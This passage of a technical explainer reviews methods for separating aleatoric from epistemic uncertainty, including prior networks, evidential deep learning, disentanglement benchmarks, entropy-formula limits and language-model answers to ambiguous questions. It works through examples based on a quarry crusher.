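The table gives the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from three kinds of unfamiliar image. The ordinary network and the dropout passes use the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The prior network uses differential entropy, which measures how evenly spread the Dirichlet's density is and is highest when that density is flat.

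| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | Dropout | Prior network |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.985 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.946 |
| Other objects (TinyImageNet) | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.946 |

The prior network was clearly better, but it was trained on 50,000 examples of unfamiliar photographs, while the other methods used none. The results in the table therefore reflect the effect of those examples as well as that of the Dirichlet output. As with the "anything else" class, the result also depends on how closely the examples resemble the inputs the network receives later.

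On familiar photographs, the prior network's highest class probability was no better than the ordinary network's at separating wrong predictions from correct ones (AUROC 0.922 against 0.924). The prior network also had a slightly higher error rate (8.5 against 8.0 per cent).

CIFAR-10 has little data uncertainty because its classes are distinct, so Malinin and Gales used noisy digits to test whether prior networks can separate data uncertainty from unfamiliarity. They added strong noise to the digits in both training and testing, and used characters from other alphabets as unfamiliar inputs. With the noise, the AUROC for detecting these characters from an ordinary network's entropy fell from 0.988 to 0.584, because the network was unsure about both the noisy digits and the characters. The prior network's differential entropy still reached 0.998. This is the study's best evidence that the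 method can distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity.

### What happens when labels conflict

In the same noisy test, the prior network's mutual information had an AUROC of 0.223. It was therefore usually higher for familiar digits than for the foreign characters, even though it should measure distributional uncertainty.

The training loss probably explains this. Suppose half of the records at one crusher setting are overloads. The targets are then split evenly between (100, 1) and (1, 100), and training fits a single Dirichlet to both. The desired Dirichlet, (50, 50), has almost no density near either target, so the loss is lowest at about (0.21, 0.21) instead. That Dirichlet has most of its density close to an overload probability of 0 or 100 per cent.

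| Output | Standard deviation | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | 5 points | 0.007 bits | −2.3 bits |
| (1, 1) | 29 points | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |
| (0.21, 0.21) | 42 points | 0.66 bits | −2.8 bits |

Mutual information is higher for this familiar but ambiguous setting than for complete ignorance, so it ranks the two incorrectly as a measure of unfamiliarity. Differential entropy ranks them correctly because it is highest for the flat distribution, which represents complete ignorance.

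*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same flaw and notes that it can also reduce accuracy. Malinin and Gales corrected the flaw in 2019 by swapping the two distributions in the divergence. The best output is then the Dirichlet whose parameters are the average of the targets', here (50.5, 50.5).

### Evidential learning

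People who build classifiers often have no good examples of unfamiliar inputs to train on. Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018, also outputs a Dirichlet distribution but trains without such examples.

The idea is to treat the parameters as counts of evidence. This is exact Bayesian reasoning for repeated trials under identical conditions. Someone who starts from (1, 1) and sees three overloads and one normal minute arrives at (4, 2). A network rarely receives the same input twice, so it has to estimate how much evidence the training data provide about each new input.

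Most evidential classifiers minimize a loss of the form

average label loss over draws from the Dirichlet + λ × KL(output ‖ flat Dirichlet)

The label loss is either the squared error or the −log of the probability given to the recorded class. The second term, the regularizer, penalizes distributions far from flat, and the engineer chooses its weight λ. Shen and colleagues proved that, with the logarithmic loss, the combined loss is equivalent to the corrected loss for prior networks when no unfamiliar inputs are used. In their tests on photographs, a prior network trained on unfamiliar images had no clear advantage over a similar network that wasn't.

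### Why labels do not determine the spread

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that this kind of training cannot produce a faithful measure of epistemic uncertainty. Labels provide evidence about a probability. If an overload occurs in 500 of 1,000 minutes at the same setting, the chance of one is close to 50 per cent. But that chance is one fixed number, so nobody can collect a sample of chances and fit a distribution to it. The spread of such a distribution describes how much someone knows about the chance, and no record contains a label for that, so something else in the training has to determine the spread.

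One type of loss scores only the average probability. Under the logarithmic loss (with natural logarithms), an average probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 whether the parameters are (50, 50) or (1, 1), so the loss does not determine the spread. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) find that most evidential methods for regression use losses of this type, and prove that such losses have no unique best distribution. This may be why evidential regression showed no response when Bahl and colleagues cut a gap into their amplitude data.

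The evidential classifiers instead compute the loss for each probability drawn from the Dirichlet and average the results. Without the regularizer, any spread raises this average loss. Under squared error, it equals the loss of the average probability plus the variance. Under the logarithmic loss, when the average probability is one half, the average loss is 1 with Dirichlet parameters (1, 1), 0.698 with (50, 50) and 0.693 with no spread. Training therefore favors zero spread, even if the network has seen only one overload and one normal minute.

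The regularizer prevents this collapse, but it then sets the spread itself. Let η be the true class probabilities at some input. With the logarithmic loss, the average loss there is

−Σ η_c × average of log π_c − λ × differential entropy of the output

plus a constant. The log density of a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + η/λ is Σ (η_c/λ) log π_c, plus another constant. The average loss therefore equals λ times the divergence of the output from that Dirichlet, again plus a constant, and it is lowest when the two are the same:

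best parameters = 1 + η/λ

The number of training records doesn't appear in this result, which Shen and colleagues proved in a more general form. The table shows what this result implies when the true chance of overload is 50 per cent.

| λ | Best parameters | Standard deviation | Aleatoric estimate | Evenly split records that would justify this spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2, 2) | 22 points | 0.84 bits | 2 |
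| 0.1 | (6, 6) | 14 points | 0.94 bits | 10 |
| 0.01 | (51, 51) | 5 points | 0.99 bits | 100 |

With λ = 0.1, the network's uncertainty is what would be appropriate after seeing ten records, whether it has trained on a hundred or a million. The aleatoric estimate also changes with λ, although the true entropy is always 1 bit.

Bengs and colleagues explain that ordinary Bayesian learning applies the prior once to the whole data set, so its influence fades as records accumulate, whereas the evidential loss applies it again for every record. They consider making λ smaller as the data set grows, but object that this would again control the uncertainty from outside. For a single repeated setting, λ = 1/N would reproduce the Bayesian counts exactly. Setting λ for a network would require knowing how many records are relevant to each input, which is what the method was supposed to estimate.

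Their own formal argument was partly wrong. Shen and colleagues found that two of its three main proofs treat the differential entropy of a distribution with no spread as zero, when it is minus infinity. One of the two theorems fails once this is corrected, and the result above replaces the other with a stronger theorem.

The simulation by Bengs and colleagues is also weak support. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the reported uncertainty fell from 7.4 bits with 10 tosses to 1.6 bits with 100,000, compared with about 10 bits for a flat distribution. The values depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ, as expected if the simulation applied the regularizer only once to the whole data set.

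Shen and colleagues provide better evidence from training several evidential methods on samples of different sizes from real image data. Accuracy rose with more data, but the epistemic estimate stayed almost constant, while changing λ changed the aleatoric estimate. Their theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum, so the experiments help confirm that the problem also occurs in practice.

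### Ranking inputs without a scale

A defender of these methods can reply that many tasks only require the scores to rank inputs. Detecting unfamiliar inputs or choosing which examples to label next only requires that the more uncertain input have the higher score. Jürgens and colleagues, who are critics of these methods, acknowledge that most researchers use the scores this way.

Shen and colleagues also accept that evidential networks detect unfamiliar inputs efficiently. They explain this by comparing them with older detectors that train a classifier to produce large total outputs on familiar inputs. The evidential loss likewise pushes the precision on familiar inputs towards the number of classes plus 1/λ. The precision is often lower on unfamiliar inputs, but without unfamiliar training examples the loss does not ensure this. In their tests on CIFAR-10, with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1,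 smaller values gave better detection. An engineer would therefore choose λ to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and the resulting spread would be a poor measure of how much evidence the network has.

The reply is sound for sorting inputs, but it doesn't help an operator who needs a range for the chance of overload. A control policy that weighs epistemic against aleatoric variance can't use such a score either, because λ affects both.

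### Giving the spread its own training data

Work on regularizers continues, for example in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025). Other fixes give the network a training signal for the spread.

Jürgens and colleagues define the right spread as the variation between networks' predictions for an input when each network is trained on a newly collected data set. For the chance of heads estimated from 100 tosses of a fair coin, this spread is 5 percentage points, and it shrinks with more tosses. Collecting a real data set repeatedly is impractical, so Shen and colleagues approximate the spread by training networks on different random subsets of the data. They then train one Dirichlet network to reproduce the distribution of those networks' predictions, a procedure known as distillation.

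Distilling an ensemble into one network provides the sample of probabilities that is missing from ordinary labels. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the distilled network's epistemic estimate fell as the amount of data grew, and the method was among the best at detecting both unfamiliar images and wrong predictions, especially on CIFAR-100. The engineer still has to train several networks, but users run only one. That network also inherits the ensemble's weaknesses, such as a misspecification that all members share.

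Two studies from 2026 train their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty on human disagreement. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) uses networks that first predict human-readable attributes of a text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. Five small predictors share one language model, and the variance between their predictions is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A separate output learns to predict how much human annotators disagreed.

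On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.74 with annotator disagreement, compared with 0.29 for an evidential network. The comparison is uneven because only the new method was trained on that disagreement. The epistemic estimate correlated modestly better with prediction errors, at 0.25, compared with 0.14 for the evidential network and 0.20 for an ordinary ensemble.

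*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training both parts directly, the aleatoric output on the entropy of the annotators' labels and the epistemic output on the size of the network's own errors. The two outputs have separate parameters and receive different projections of the text's features, so neither output's loss can alter the other output.

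On five data sets, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods such as ensembles and dropout. Part of this difference comes from an extra penalty on the correlation itself. Without the penalty, the correlation on restaurant reviews was 0.12 to 0.23, still far lower than for the standard methods.

Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that low correlation doesn't prove the separation is correct. Prediction error is a questionable target for epistemic uncertainty because it depends partly on chance, which is also a problem for novelty scores based on forecast errors. A network that correctly predicts a probability of 50 per cent has an error of 0.5 whichever label appears, while one that correctly predicts 90 per cent has an average error of 0.18. The epistemic output can therefore learn to flag ambiguous texts, and a penalty on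 correlation may hide this without correcting it.

The true uncertainties can also be correlated. A crusher may run erratically at high speeds, and the quarry may therefore have few records from those speeds. A method that forced the two estimates to be uncorrelated would then get at least one of them wrong.

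## Testing the separation where the true uncertainty is known

To judge whether two uncertainty estimates are too strongly correlated, one must know how strongly the true uncertainties are correlated. In the amplitude experiments, Bahl and colleagues knew the true noise but had no exact epistemic uncertainty to compare their estimates with. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) introduces regression tasks in which both are known for every input.

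### Posterior risk

A limited set of records is compatible with many functions. If we know how probable each function was before we saw the records (the prior), Bayes' rule gives its probability afterwards. Wizgall and colleagues call the resulting distribution the reference posterior. It depends on the records and the process that generated them, but not on the network under test.

The posterior risk of a prediction is its expected loss over all functions in the reference posterior and all outcomes they allow. Under squared error, it is

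posterior risk = noise variance + posterior variance + (prediction − posterior mean)²

The noise variance is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part consists of the posterior variance and the "deployment gap". The posterior variance measures how much the plausible functions differ at this input. The deployment gap is the squared distance between the network's prediction and the best prediction possible from the records.

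Suppose the average load at some setting is uncertain given the crusher's records, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, and the load varies around its average with a variance of 4. A network that predicts 13 has a posterior risk of 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, of which 1 + 9 = 10 is epistemic.

Two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty would give different values. One is the posterior variance, which is 1 whatever the network predicts, so a badly fitting network gets the same uncertainty as a good one. The other is the squared distance between the prediction and the true function, which is zero if the true average happens to be 13, even though the operator could not have known that the guess was correct.

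### Real inputs with invented labels

Wizgall and colleagues kept the inputs of 13 public data sets, on subjects such as concrete strength, wine quality and diamond prices, and discarded the labels. For each task, they drew a random function from a prior, computed its values at the training inputs and added Gaussian noise of known variance. They then conditioned the prior on the resulting data and stored 1,000 functions drawn from the posterior.

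Using one prior for both steps makes the posterior correct by construction, unless the software is faulty or the sampling hasn't converged. In a check, the true function lay inside the posterior's central 90 per cent interval 90 per cent of the time.

The functions came from three priors: Gaussian processes, sums of 200 decision trees (which jump from one value to another) and small Bayesian neural networks. The noise was constant, rose steadily in one direction, was high in two separate regions or jumped at a boundary. The training inputs either covered the whole range or left out the 20% farthest from the centre. The benchmark therefore had 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks, each repeated with ten random seeds. The added noise could equally represent a bad gauge or a load that really varies, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a method can tell those two apart.

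### How 17 methods performed

Each method returned a prediction, an aleatoric estimate and an epistemic estimate. Wizgall and colleagues tuned the methods only on how well the total uncertainty fitted held-out labels, so tuning did not favor any particular split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They scored the estimates by their rank correlation with the true values. This correlation is 1 if ranking the inputs by estimate and by true value gives the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

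The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The two methods that did best on both were a pair of Gaussian processes, one for the mean and one for the noise level, and a version of SNGP, the network with a Gaussian process as its last layer, with an added variance output. An evidential network and a method that predicts errors directly had the lowest scores.

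The ensemble was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had only ten members. Random error in a variance estimated from ten draws is enough to limit the rank correlation to about 0.7, compared with about 0.97 for dropout with 128 passes. The tasks, with at most 21 inputs and a few thousand training records, may also favour Gaussian processes. Methods ranked higher when the true function came from a prior like their own, but the best and worst methods were the same under all three priors.

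A second network with a Gaussian process on its features reached a correlation of 0.38 with epistemic uncertainty, compared with 0.65 for SNGP. One difference is that SNGP uses spectral normalization, which limits how far each layer can stretch the distances between inputs. Wizgall and colleagues added it to other networks to test whether it caused the higher correlation. It raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.11 for methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features. Strong weight decay, a more general way of restraining a network, raised it by at most half as much. Spectral normalization made no difference for ensembles and dropout, so the advice to use it applies to single-network methods.

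### How much entanglement is right

In these tasks, the noise variance and the posterior variance had a rank correlation of 0.42. Some correlation should exist, because noisier records constrain a function less. For example, the average of thirty independent records at one setting has a variance of 4/30 = 0.13 if each record has a variance of 4, and 8/30 = 0.27 if each has a variance of 8.

Wizgall and colleagues therefore define excess entanglement as the correlation between the estimates minus the correlation between the true values. The table shows excess entanglement for two definitions of the true epistemic uncertainty.

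| Method | Correlation between its estimates | Excess, posterior variance only | Excess, with deployment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with evidential outputs | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Pair of Gaussian processes | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| SNGP with variance output | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |

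The ensemble's estimates are slightly less correlated than they should be when the posterior variance is used as the reference. The two most accurate methods have more excess entanglement than the ensemble, so low excess entanglement is poor evidence that a method is accurate.

In evidential regression, the epistemic estimate is the aleatoric estimate divided by another output of the model. The two estimates therefore rise and fall together unless that output varies a lot, and it evidently didn't for the boosted trees.

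Natural parameters, one of the remedies for hard examples that look noisy, can also increase entanglement. They raised the ensemble's correlation from 0.36 to 0.53. Wizgall and colleagues suggest a possible explanation. With these parameters, the predicted mean is the network's first output multiplied by the predicted variance, so the same disagreement in that output produces a larger disagreement between means where the noise is high. The explanation remains tentative because dropout showed no such increase.

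### Red wine as an unfamiliar input

Most earlier studies judged epistemic estimates by how well they detected unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues tested this shortcut by training on white wines and using the epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. The two kinds of wine differ greatly in chemistry, and the Mahalanobis distance alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.98. The test ranked the methods much as the main benchmark did, with an agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0.5 means no association.

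They then kept only red and white wines at matching distances from the training data. The remaining red wines still had unusual combinations of features, and where the exact posterior was available, its variance was 1.36 times as high for the red wines as for the white. Agreement between the two rankings fell to 0.64. The ensemble now did best, with an AUROC of 0.67, while the pair of Gaussian processes and SNGP dropped to 0.53 and 0.55. Among the white wines, however, these two followed the true posterior variance much more closely than the ensemble did. The method with the best detection score therefore depended on the kind of shift. This was only one pair of wines, but the result fits Li and colleagues' finding that no detector suits every shift.

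The framework covers only regression so far. For classification, *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) tested six methods on three artificial two-class problems with a known generating function. All six were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the four based on neural networks reliably became more uncertain away from the training data.

A network can easily be well calibrated and still give poor warnings. After one minute of records with one overload, a rule that reports the observed frequency gives a 100 per cent chance of overload, while Bayesian reasoning from a flat prior gives 67 per cent. The frequency rule is nevertheless unbiased over repeated samples. After a thousand minutes the two rules nearly agree, so a calibration test on inputs with many records can't show which rule a network resembles where records are scarce.

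### Image benchmarks and the disentanglement error

Before this framework, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared many methods on two image collections with several human labels per image. They concluded that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from the usual formulas were highly correlated and "not disentangled", with rank correlations of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on ImageNet. They also concluded that no single estimate was best for every task.

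de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that such correlations prove little, because the true uncertainties may be correlated as well. The 2026 framework, of which Mucsányi is a co-author, agrees and finds the problem less severe than he had first reported, at least for the posterior variance.

de Jong and colleagues set two requirements instead. Consistency means that each estimate follows its own source of uncertainty. Orthogonality means that it stays the same when only the other source changes. Consistency alone is too weak a test. A method that returned the total uncertainty under both names would pass it, because the total rises with either source.

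They test both requirements by retraining the networks under altered conditions. To change epistemic uncertainty, they train on between 1 and 100 per cent of the data. To change aleatoric uncertainty, they shuffle between 0 and 100 per cent of the training labels. The error rate on test images stands in for the true uncertainty. The disentanglement error is

¼ (|r(A, noise) − 1| + |r(E, size) − 1| + |r(A, size)| + |r(E, noise)|)

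where r(A, noise) is the correlation between the average aleatoric estimate and the error rate as label noise changes, r(E, size) is the same for the epistemic estimate as the amount of data changes, and so on. Zero is perfect.

Suppose five training runs give these results.

| Training data | Error rate | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the images | 30% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
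| 50% of the images | 20% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| All images | 10% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| All images, some labels shuffled | 20% | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| All images, more labels shuffled | 30% | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In the last three rows, the aleatoric estimate rises in step with the error rate, so r(A, noise) is 1. The epistemic estimate goes up and back down, so r(E, noise) is 0. In the first three rows, the epistemic estimate falls with the error rate, so r(E, size) is 1. But the aleatoric estimate rises as the data grow, which makes r(A, size) −1 instead of 0. The disentanglement error is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.25. A method that reported the total uncertainty as both estimates would score 0.5 if the total followed the error rate perfectly.

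The invented numbers resemble those de Jong and colleagues found for an ensemble of three networks trained on ImageNet. With the entropy formulas, the terms were 0.001, 0.026, 0.947 and 0.015, and the disentanglement error was 0.248. The epistemic estimate met both requirements, but the aleatoric estimate failed orthogonality almost completely. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate also increased with the amount of data, probably because networks trained on few images fit them exactly and then give overconfident probabilities.

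Starting from a pretrained network made the separation worse. Three networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 from the same ImageNet network made predictions that hardly differed, and their disentanglement error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) also reports stronger entanglement in pretrained networks. This matters because many engineers start from a pretrained network to save computation.

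The disentanglement error has its own weaknesses. It uses correlations, which don't depend on the size of a change, so an aleatoric estimate that steadily drifts by 1 per cent scores as badly as one that steadily doubles. Each ImageNet correlation comes from only four training runs. Requiring epistemic uncertainty to stay the same as label noise increases is also too strict, because noisier labels constrain a function less. The test compares averages over whole data sets, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the split is right for a single image.

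### Limits of the entropy formulas

Part of the trouble comes from the formulas themselves, whichever network is used. If every network gives an even chance of overload, the average entropy equals the maximum total of 1 bit, so the mutual information must be zero. The formula therefore cannot show that an event is both close to a coin flip and poorly understood.

In 2023, Wimmer and colleagues proposed axioms for measures of epistemic uncertainty and showed that mutual information breaks some of them. According to Toure and Stephens, one of these axioms requires the measure not to depend on where the predictions lie, only on how they spread. Two networks that give 45 and 55 per cent have a mutual information of 0.007 bits. Two that give 1 and 11 per cent are also ten points apart, but their mutual information is 0.037 bits, five times as much. An approximation shows why:

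mutual information ≈ ½ Σ (variance of a class's probability / its average probability)

in units of natural logarithms, summed over the classes. The same variance counts for more when the class is rare.

Toure and Stephens see this as an advantage. The variance of a probability that averages 1 per cent can't exceed about 0.01, so disagreement about a rare but dangerous condition would barely affect a measure based on variance alone. They use each class's term in the sum as a separate indicator. On eye photographs from diabetic patients, they referred the cases with the most uncertainty about the severe grades to a doctor. This reduced the risk from missed severe cases among the remaining patients by 35 per cent compared with choosing referrals by mutual information. Whether the axiom is reasonable therefore depends on the use, and a hospital may have good reason to reject it.

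A more basic limit comes from having few networks. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) worked out which pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values a given number of networks can produce. Moving the predictions of two unsure networks further apart, one towards "overload" and the other equally far towards "no overload", keeps the average prediction and the total uncertainty unchanged. It lowers the average entropy because the entropy curve bends downwards. Repeating this step until at most one network is unsure gives the largest possible epistemic part for that total.

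The table shows this limit for five networks, four of which are certain that there will be no overload.

| Fifth network's chance of overload | Total | Aleatoric | Largest possible epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.021 bits | 0.016 | 0.005 | 22% |
| 10% | 0.141 bits | 0.094 | 0.048 | 34% |
| 50% | 0.469 bits | 0.200 | 0.269 | 57% |
| 100% | 0.722 bits | 0 | 0.722 | 100% |

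If the total is 0.141 bits, the epistemic estimate from five networks can't exceed about a third of it, however little data they were trained on. If 49 of 50 networks were certain of "no overload" and one was certain of "overload", the total would again be 0.141 bits, but all of it would be epistemic. For N networks, the restriction applies only where the aleatoric estimate is at most 1/N bits, so this range shrinks as the ensemble grows. Christensen and colleagues proved the shape of the restriction's boundary for two classes. For more classes, the shape is a conjecture supported by their simulations.

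### Epistemic uncertainty that shrinks as networks grow

Larger networks tend to give more confident predictions, for which the formula forces the epistemic share to be small. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters. As the networks grew, both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates fell, and the epistemic share dropped to about 20 per cent. The aleatoric estimate was often better than the epistemic one at detecting unfamiliar images. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the epistemic share again, even after a correction for small ensembles' tendency to underestimate it.

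Some decline is reasonable, since the larger networks were also more accurate. But Christensen and colleagues cite work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which epistemic uncertainty became small in large models even when training data was scarce, and in that case the decline is plainly wrong. Christensen and colleagues also cite Kirsch's explanation that a large network may average over many smaller ones inside itself, so that separately trained copies arrive at similar answers. This internal averaging and the limit on attainable values could both contribute to the decline, and neither depends on how much can be learned about the crusher from the records.

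### Errors that all networks share

Even an unlimited number of networks would miss the bias they all share, because neither the variance formula nor the entropy formula includes it. Bayesian networks also miss it when the model is misspecified. For example, when someone fits a straight line to a curve, the posterior variance approaches zero as records accumulate, but the distance between the best line and the curve doesn't shrink. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman state this conclusion in the title of their 2026 position paper, *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*.

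Within the training region, the variance output absorbs the shared bias, as in the amplitude experiments. With a bias of 3 and a load variance of 4, it would converge to about 3² + 4 = 13. The intervals would be wide enough, but the operator would attribute to the rock an error that a better network could remove. Outside the training region, the network has no errors to learn from, so the total uncertainty is wrong too.

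A Bayesian can fairly reply that the posterior is only meant to express uncertainty within a model. The further claim that a flexible network has little bias needs evidence. In the benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues, every method's estimates followed the posterior variance more closely than they followed the epistemic uncertainty that includes the deployment gap. The methods included flexible networks, and the engineers had tuned each method to the task.

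### Predicting the error directly

Disagreement among an ensemble's members doesn't reveal the errors they share, so another approach is to measure errors on data that the network wasn't trained on. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP). An engineer sets some records aside, trains the main network on the rest and computes its squared error on each held-out record. The engineer then trains a second network to predict this error from the inputs. Subtracting the noise variance from the predicted error leaves the excess error, which includes bias as well as variance.

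The subtraction requires the noise variance at each input. Suppose the noise variance is 4 at one crusher setting and 1 at another, and the excess errors are 0.4 and 2. A perfect error predictor returns 4.4 and 3, and subtracting each setting's noise variance gives the correct excess errors. If the engineer knows only the overall average error of 3.7 and subtracts that instead, the results are 0.7 and −0.7, which wrongly rank the first setting above the second.

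Wizgall and colleagues had to use a constant noise estimate because their tasks provide no repeated measurements at the same input. Their version of DEUP was one of the two worst methods for epistemic uncertainty, which is little evidence of how DEUP would perform with a good noise estimate. But the constant may not be the only cause of the poor result, because the ranking of methods barely changed across the four noise patterns, one of which was constant noise.

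A shortage of held-out records probably contributed, because squared errors vary widely. If the errors follow a bell curve with a variance of 4.4, their squares have a standard deviation of about 6.2. Measuring an excess of 0.4 to within 0.2 would then take (6.2/0.2)², or roughly 1,000, held-out records near that setting alone. The benchmark's held-out sets had between about 70 and 950 records for the whole range of inputs. DEUP is therefore most promising where the bias is large compared with the noise. It also can't learn the error at 1,600 revolutions a minute from held-out records at 1,000.

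### Several labels for one input

Repeated labels can supply the missing noise estimate and also test the separation. Suppose a classifier gives a 50 per cent chance of a defect for each of 1,000 photographs of machine parts. Each photograph may be ambiguous, so that an expert would call it defective half the time. Alternatively, half of the photographs may show clear defects and the other half none, but the network can't tell them apart. With one label per photograph, about 500 would be labelled "defective" in both cases, and the forecasts would look well calibrated.

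Two independent labels per photograph separate the cases. They disagree half the time if every photograph is ambiguous and never if every photograph is clear. In general, if p is the true probability for a photograph, two labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single label. For all photographs that receive the same forecast q, this gives

aleatoric variance = ½ × rate of disagreement

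epistemic variance = q(1 − q) − aleatoric variance

If the labels disagree for 200 of the 1,000 photographs, the aleatoric variance is 0.10 and the epistemic variance is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. If every member of an ensemble gave 50 per cent, the ensemble's estimates would be 0.25 for the aleatoric variance and zero for the epistemic variance. We can detect this error by comparing the estimates with the values calculated from the labels, even though all the members share it.

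Higher-order calibration extends this idea. The network outputs a distribution over probabilities, as a prior network does, and the engineer checks it against several labels for each input instead of one. Among inputs with the same output, the stated distribution should match the actual distribution of p. Two labels per input are enough to check the mean and variance of the stated distribution. Entropy depends on finer details of the distribution, so checking the entropy formulas takes more labels.

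The result is an average over a group that may contain both clear and ambiguous photographs, and it applies only to new data of the same kind. The labels must also be independent for a given input. If two annotators follow the same mistaken guideline, they agree too often and the estimated aleatoric variance is too low. Careless mistakes raise the estimate, so this check does not separate label noise from randomness in the target.

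The greatest obstacle is getting several labels for the same input. Mucsányi and colleagues limited their benchmark to two data sets because these were the only larger ones that had them. An operator can sometimes repeat a machine's run at the same settings, but an outcome such as a share's return on a particular day occurs only once.

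## Language models asked ambiguous questions

A language model asked the same question fifty times gives varying answers, because it writes each answer piece by piece and picks each piece at random according to the probabilities it computes. These answers are all draws from the model's own predictive distribution, so they don't replace several independent labels for the same input.

A model asked to name a drug for type 2 diabetes might answer "metformin" half the time and "sulfonylureas" the other half. Doctors prescribe both, so the model may have learned the subject well. If a model asked which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack answers "insulin" half the time and "cortisol" the other half, it hasn't learned the answer, because only insulin is right. The entropy of the answers is 1 bit in both cases, but it reflects a stochastic target in the first and model uncertainty in the second.

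### Questions with known answer distributions

Most tests of uncertainty estimates for language models use questions with a single right answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) built two sets of questions that can have several right answers, MAQA* (468 questions) and AmbigQA* (2,553 questions). To estimate how probable each answer should be, they counted how often it appears with the question's key words in the English Wikipedia, and used a second model to check that the passages state the fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 67 and 33 per cent. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

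If p* is this reference distribution and p is the model's own, the aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of p* and the true epistemic uncertainty is the divergence KL(p* ‖ p). To estimate p, the researchers drew 30 answers per question and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" counted as one answer.

They tested seven estimators on three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5), each with and without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 without that training. A score is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimate also has the higher true epistemic uncertainty, so guessing would score 0.5. TriviaQA is an older collection of questions that each have one right answer.

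| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over groups of answers ("semantic entropy") | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| One minus the probability of the likeliest answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Entropy weighted by the relevance of each word | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Change after the model sees an earlier answer | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe of the network's internal values | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
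| Small network on the same values | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Mutual information across the three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

No estimator exceeded 0.65 on MAQA* or 0.67 on AmbigQA* with any of the six models. AmbigQA* is probably easier because many of its questions are barely ambiguous. On the most ambiguous questions, several estimators ranked worse than chance.

A larger model doesn't seem to help when questions are ambiguous. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's score improved from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues explain that small models often haven't learned the answers and produce arbitrary ones, so variation in their answers indicates ignorance. Larger models match the reference distributions better, and more of the variation in their answers reflects the ambiguity of the questions.

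### Why one right answer makes the problem easy

If only one answer is right, the true epistemic uncertainty is −log p(right answer), so high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. For example, a model that spreads its answers evenly over four options gives the right one a probability of at most 25 per cent, which makes the epistemic uncertainty at least 2 bits.

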